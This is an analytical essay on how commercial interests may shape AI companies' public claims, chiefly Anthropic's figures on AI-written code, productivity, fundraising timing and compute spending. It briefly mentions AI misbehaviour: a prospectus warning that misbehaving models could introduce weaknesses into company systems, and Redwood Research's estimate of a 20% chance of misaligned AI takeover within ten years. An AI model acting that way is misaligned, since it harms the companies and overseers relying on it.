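Anthropic charges by usage, which gives it a particular interest in selling end-to-end software work rather than answers to questions about code. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). A programmer's question that takes 5,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to answer costs four cents. An agent that reads two million tokens of a company's code and writes 100,000 costs $10, or 250 times as much, before discounts for text it reads repeatedly.

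The most quoted estimate of how companies divide their coding work between AI suppliers comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, the leading supplier. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) traces the claim that Claude has 54% of the enterprise coding market to Menlo's November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers. Inter Capital puts Claude's share at 42% to 54%, against roughly 21% for OpenAI, and calls the data independent, though the top of the range appears to be Menlo's figure.

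Dividing Claude Code's $2.5 billion in revenue by 54% doesn't give the size of the market, because the two figures cover different things. The 54% is a share of companies' coding work, including work they do in other firms' tools that run on Claude. The $2.5 billion excludes those tools and includes individual subscribers.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have similar interests. OpenAI launched its own coding agents in April and May 2025, soon after Claude Code. Google sells a coding tool, Antigravity, and also gains when Anthropic does well, since it owns part of the company and has a contract worth at least $121.3 billion to host its models. Microsoft sells Copilot. Yet in 2025 Nadella put AI's share of Microsoft's code at 20–30%, while Amodei was forecasting 90%. Both men's companies sold coding tools, so the desire to sell them can't fully explain what either said.

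Mathematics brings in much less money than coding. Sacra notes that Anthropic has not disclosed any significant revenue from scientific research. Companies don't have to sell proofs to benefit from them, though, since a famous proof may help them recruit researchers and impress investors.

### Choosing a flattering measure

The share of code that AI writes sounds more impressive than its effect on output. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, though the figure might suggest a tenfold gain. A commenter on the post was surprised, and would have expected at least a fourfold gain if AI wrote 90% of the code that engineers committed. The commenter followed the subject closely, and people who see only the headline are likely to be further off.

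In January 2026, a spokesperson said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of Anthropic's code. The next month, Patel asked Amodei why the company with the best coding model had not pulled further ahead of its rivals if the model made its engineers so much more productive. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15–20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Both statements may have been true, but the spokesperson's gives a much more flattering impression.

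He had just told Patel that the share of lines was a weak criterion, so he was not hiding the difference. But he had publicised the share of lines for almost a year and gave the smaller figure only when an interviewer pressed him about productivity.

Anthropic is more careful in its prospectus, where it states that models write "a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The statement gives no percentage and is part of a warning that misbehaving models could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems. American law allows investors to sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has good reason to be vague. It also has a reason to list every conceivable danger, so a prospectus isn't neutral either.

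Nolan thinks the warnings in Anthropic's S-1, which include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", may be the wildest that any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic said less about powerful AI because it wanted to sell shares.

### Leaving a misreading uncorrected

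In October 2025, Amodei told Benioff that his 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He qualified this moments later, but journalists mostly reported only the first statement. Redwood thought Amodei could have done much more to avoid making a false claim, and did not blame the journalists. It was more concerned by his failure to admit an error than by the bold forecast.

Benioff's company, Salesforce, owns a stake in Anthropic that Sacra values at about $5 billion, so he was not a disinterested interviewer. His interest did not stop him from asking the question that led to the qualification, though.

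Redwood wrote that misconceptions convenient for Anthropic's leaders tend to survive even when some of those leaders know they are false. Its main examples concern safety rather than code, such as a belief among staff that Anthropic would not push forward the most advanced AI. Redwood conceded that the company may have had defensible reasons for pushing it forward anyway. This is a judgement, given without evidence of who knew what, so it is weaker support than the transcript of the Benioff interview.

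Redwood advised distrusting Amodei's off-the-cuff numbers when he has a reason to skew them, and trusting precise claims in Anthropic's formal documents, where more people can catch a falsehood. It also asked Anthropic to publish a figure with a stated method. Eight months later, Anthropic did so in *When AI builds itself*, and the figure was lower than the one its leaders had been giving. This is some evidence that Redwood was right to trust the formal documents more.

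Companies other than Anthropic also benefit when a precise figure is repeated inaccurately. SmarterX, a consultancy that advises businesses on AI, opened its account of that report by saying that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic "uses". The figure covers only newly merged code, as SmarterX correctly says further down. SmarterX went on to warn readers that someone was building a 100-person version of their 1,000-person company, and invited them to read its own research on AI adoption.

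### Fundraising and the dates of the claims

Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June 2026. *When AI builds itself* came out the same week and reported that Anthropic's own engineers were merging eight times as much code. The company needed good news about productivity. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes customers who were starting to question their AI bills. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Hours after the filing, Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

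Anthropic raised money so often, however, that most of its claims came close to a deal of some kind.

| Date | Funding | Claim at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Valued at $61.5 billion | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months |
| September 2025 | Raised $13 billion at $183 billion | Claude writes "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code |
| February 2026 | Raised $30 billion at $380 billion | AI will do end-to-end coding in one or two years |
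| May–June 2026 | Raised $65 billion at $965 billion, then filed confidentially | Claude writes over 80% of merged code |
| November 2026 | Sold shares to the public | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

Deals came every few months, so the table would look much the same even if a company had ignored investors when choosing its dates. The June report also contains statements that a company would leave out of a sales document. It warned that the eightfold figure overstated the productivity gain, and it said that having the option to slow the development of the most advanced AI would probably be good.

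The Riemann proof is the clearest case in which the timing did not help to sell shares. Alpöge and Claude finished the work on 16 November, Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th, and Alpöge published on the 20th. Announcing the proof before the sale might have raised the share price. The company's lawyers may have wanted to avoid such dramatic news just before the sale, so the delay doesn't prove that Anthropic was indifferent to money. But it counts against the idea that Anthropic releases good news whenever investors are about to buy.

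Anthropic's forecasts to investors were also cautious. The Next Web reported in June that the company expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter and a run-rate above $50 billion by the end of July. Sacra puts the actual figures at $11.6 billion and $65 billion. Investors punish a company that misses its own revenue targets, so it has a reason to set them low. The forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was too high, but nobody lost money directly when it failed. Part of the difference may be that revenue a few weeks ahead is much easier to predict than the future of software.

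### Forecasts that a company can help come true

A company that trains models and writes software can do a lot to make a forecast about AI-written code come true. When Amodei predicts fast progress in coding, he is partly describing what he has told his staff to work on. He told Patel that removing whatever still prevents AI from helping to build the next AI was "one of the biggest priorities within Anthropic". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes this the core of the business plan and says that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

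Anthropic can also raise the share directly by encouraging its engineers to use Claude. Redwood suspected that some were using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test the company's own product. Any line they had Claude write for those reasons counted toward the 90%, whether or not it saved time.

Claude Code's success may have pushed the whole industry toward coding. OpenAI and Google followed with coding agents of their own. When companies invest in coding because a rival is earning money there, AI becomes more likely to improve at coding before other things.

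This influence makes the forecasts more credible in one respect, because a person in charge of a project knows things about its schedule that outsiders do not. But the result is not independent evidence for the leaders' explanation. If they chose to train models on code partly because customers were paying for it, one would expect early progress in code even if checkability mattered less than they say.

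Companies have limited power to make their own predictions come true. Anthropic controlled the model, its training and its engineers' tools, yet AI was writing only about half of the company's merged code when Amodei's deadline passed.

### Claims that cost the companies something

Amodei's forecast that demand for software engineers will eventually fall by 90% could put off the engineers who use Claude Code. Forecasts of lost jobs also give politicians a reason to tax or restrict AI. If he wanted only to sell subscriptions, he could just say that AI would make every programmer more productive.

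But employers sign the large contracts, and a forecast that they will need fewer engineers gives them a reason to buy. Investors may also value a company more highly if they think it could do the work that earns a large part of the world's wages than if they think it just sells useful software. These forecasts hurt the companies politically, but that doesn't show that the companies lose overall by making them.

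Company staff appear to believe in fast progress. In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. This makes it unlikely that Amodei is telling the public something his employees know to be false, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and staff also have a financial stake. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5–6 billion of their shares.

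Liang had less to gain from customers or investors when he named mathematics and code as testing grounds in 2024. DeepSeek sold few products, and the hedge fund he had co-founded was paying for the research. He still had a research strategy to defend, but his remark shows that the idea did not originate with companies selling coding agents. The remark supports the checkability argument more than it supports the dated forecasts, since he gave no date for either subject.

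### Amodei's computing purchases

In February 2026, Amodei had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. Patel tested his confidence by asking why Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could get, since such a system would be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei answered that ordering too much computing is dangerous, because a company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from a run-rate of roughly $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9–10 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion a year of computing on that basis and revenue grew only fivefold a year, revenue would be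 $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei said the company would have gone bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts this with the plans of larger companies. Amazon intended to spend $200 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Anthropic had announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres. The three larger companies have large profits from other businesses to absorb a mistake. Amodei said some rivals had not worked out the risks and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

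Patel thought Amodei's spending fit the view that trillions of dollars of revenue were still ten years away. Amodei rejected this and said he found it hard to imagine the industry not having trillions in revenue before 2030. He was unsure how long customers would take to adopt a very capable AI, and thought it could be one or two years, or five at most.

His caution is not good evidence that he privately expected slow progress. Even if he had been 90% sure of $1 trillion in revenue, ordering that much computing would have meant a one-in-ten chance of losing the company, a bet that a sensible person would refuse. His purchases do rule out near-certainty about the revenue, but he had never expressed near-certainty, except over ten years. However, people are more likely to repeat a phrase like "one to two years" than the "hunch" that came with it.

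Anthropic later bet much more, signing purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion by 2 November 2026. About half of the spending is due before 2031. Of that half, about $70 billion is due in the first twelve months, and the rest averages about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Run-rate revenue was $80 billion in October, so the company needs substantial growth to pay for this, but far less than tenfold growth.

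Revenue growth since then has supported Amodei's caution. Run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At that pace it would reach about 2.3 times its starting level in a year, and a company that had planned for tenfold growth would now be in serious trouble.

### Critics with interests of their own

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, after Amodei had warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang accused him of believing AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei replied that he had never said that. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, so it benefits from excitement about AI and suffers if fear leads governments to restrict it. Amodei had also argued for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would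 deprive Nvidia of customers. The exchange was mostly about motives, which can't settle how many jobs AI will eliminate.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that the companies selling them exaggerate. He has no rival model to sell, but his books and newsletter have made him one of the industry's best-known critics, so being wrong would be awkward for him. He has also long wanted to combine neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, with software that follows strict logical rules. A model that writes proofs for Lean to check is close to that combination, so both Marcus and the companies can cite the Riemann proof as support.

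One sponsor of Patel's podcast, Labelbox, sells training tasks to AI companies, but in the same episode Patel asked why companies needed so many tasks if their models could really learn. He also questioned whether coding tools made anyone more productive, citing METR's first trial. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and had "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not".

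That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the developers in that trial also had good reason to save time, yet they thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Amodei made a better point when he said that Anthropic could see the results in how often it released new models, and that it worried about competitors using its tools, which it would have little reason to do if the tools slowed people down. But frequent releases don't show how much of the speed comes from AI, since the company was also hiring and buying more computing power.

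Redwood's rejection of the claim that AI was already writing 90% of Anthropic's code carries more weight because the claim would have supported some of Redwood's own concerns. Its post puts the chance that misaligned AI systems will take over the world within ten years at about 20%, and argues that society is badly unprepared.

### How much to discount an interested claim

Suppose a company head would always announce that AI writes 90% of the company's code if that were true, and would announce it half the time if it were false, because the claim helps sales. Hearing the announcement should then double the odds that it is true. If the head would make the false announcement only one time in ten, hearing it should multiply the odds by ten. A commercial interest therefore makes a claim weaker evidence, but the claim would be evidence of the opposite only if the speaker were more likely to make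 it when it was false than when it was true.

Commercial interests give readers the most reason to discount claims about what comes after coding. Anthropic can already point to revenue from its coding tools, but its value to investors also depends on how far the same abilities spread. Sacra identifies broader professional work and scientific research as the company's main opportunities for growth. Amodei's statement that models already carry over skills from checkable tasks to other tasks would therefore benefit Anthropic greatly if people believe it.

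The speaker's motives soon stop mattering when outsiders can test a claim. Anthropic stood to gain a great deal from proving the Riemann hypothesis, but the volunteers who checked the proof had no stake in the company, and anyone with a suitable computer can repeat their checks. Claims about the share of code written by AI are much harder to test. Anthropic explained how it calculated its 80% figure, but the code is private, so only Anthropic can repeat the count.
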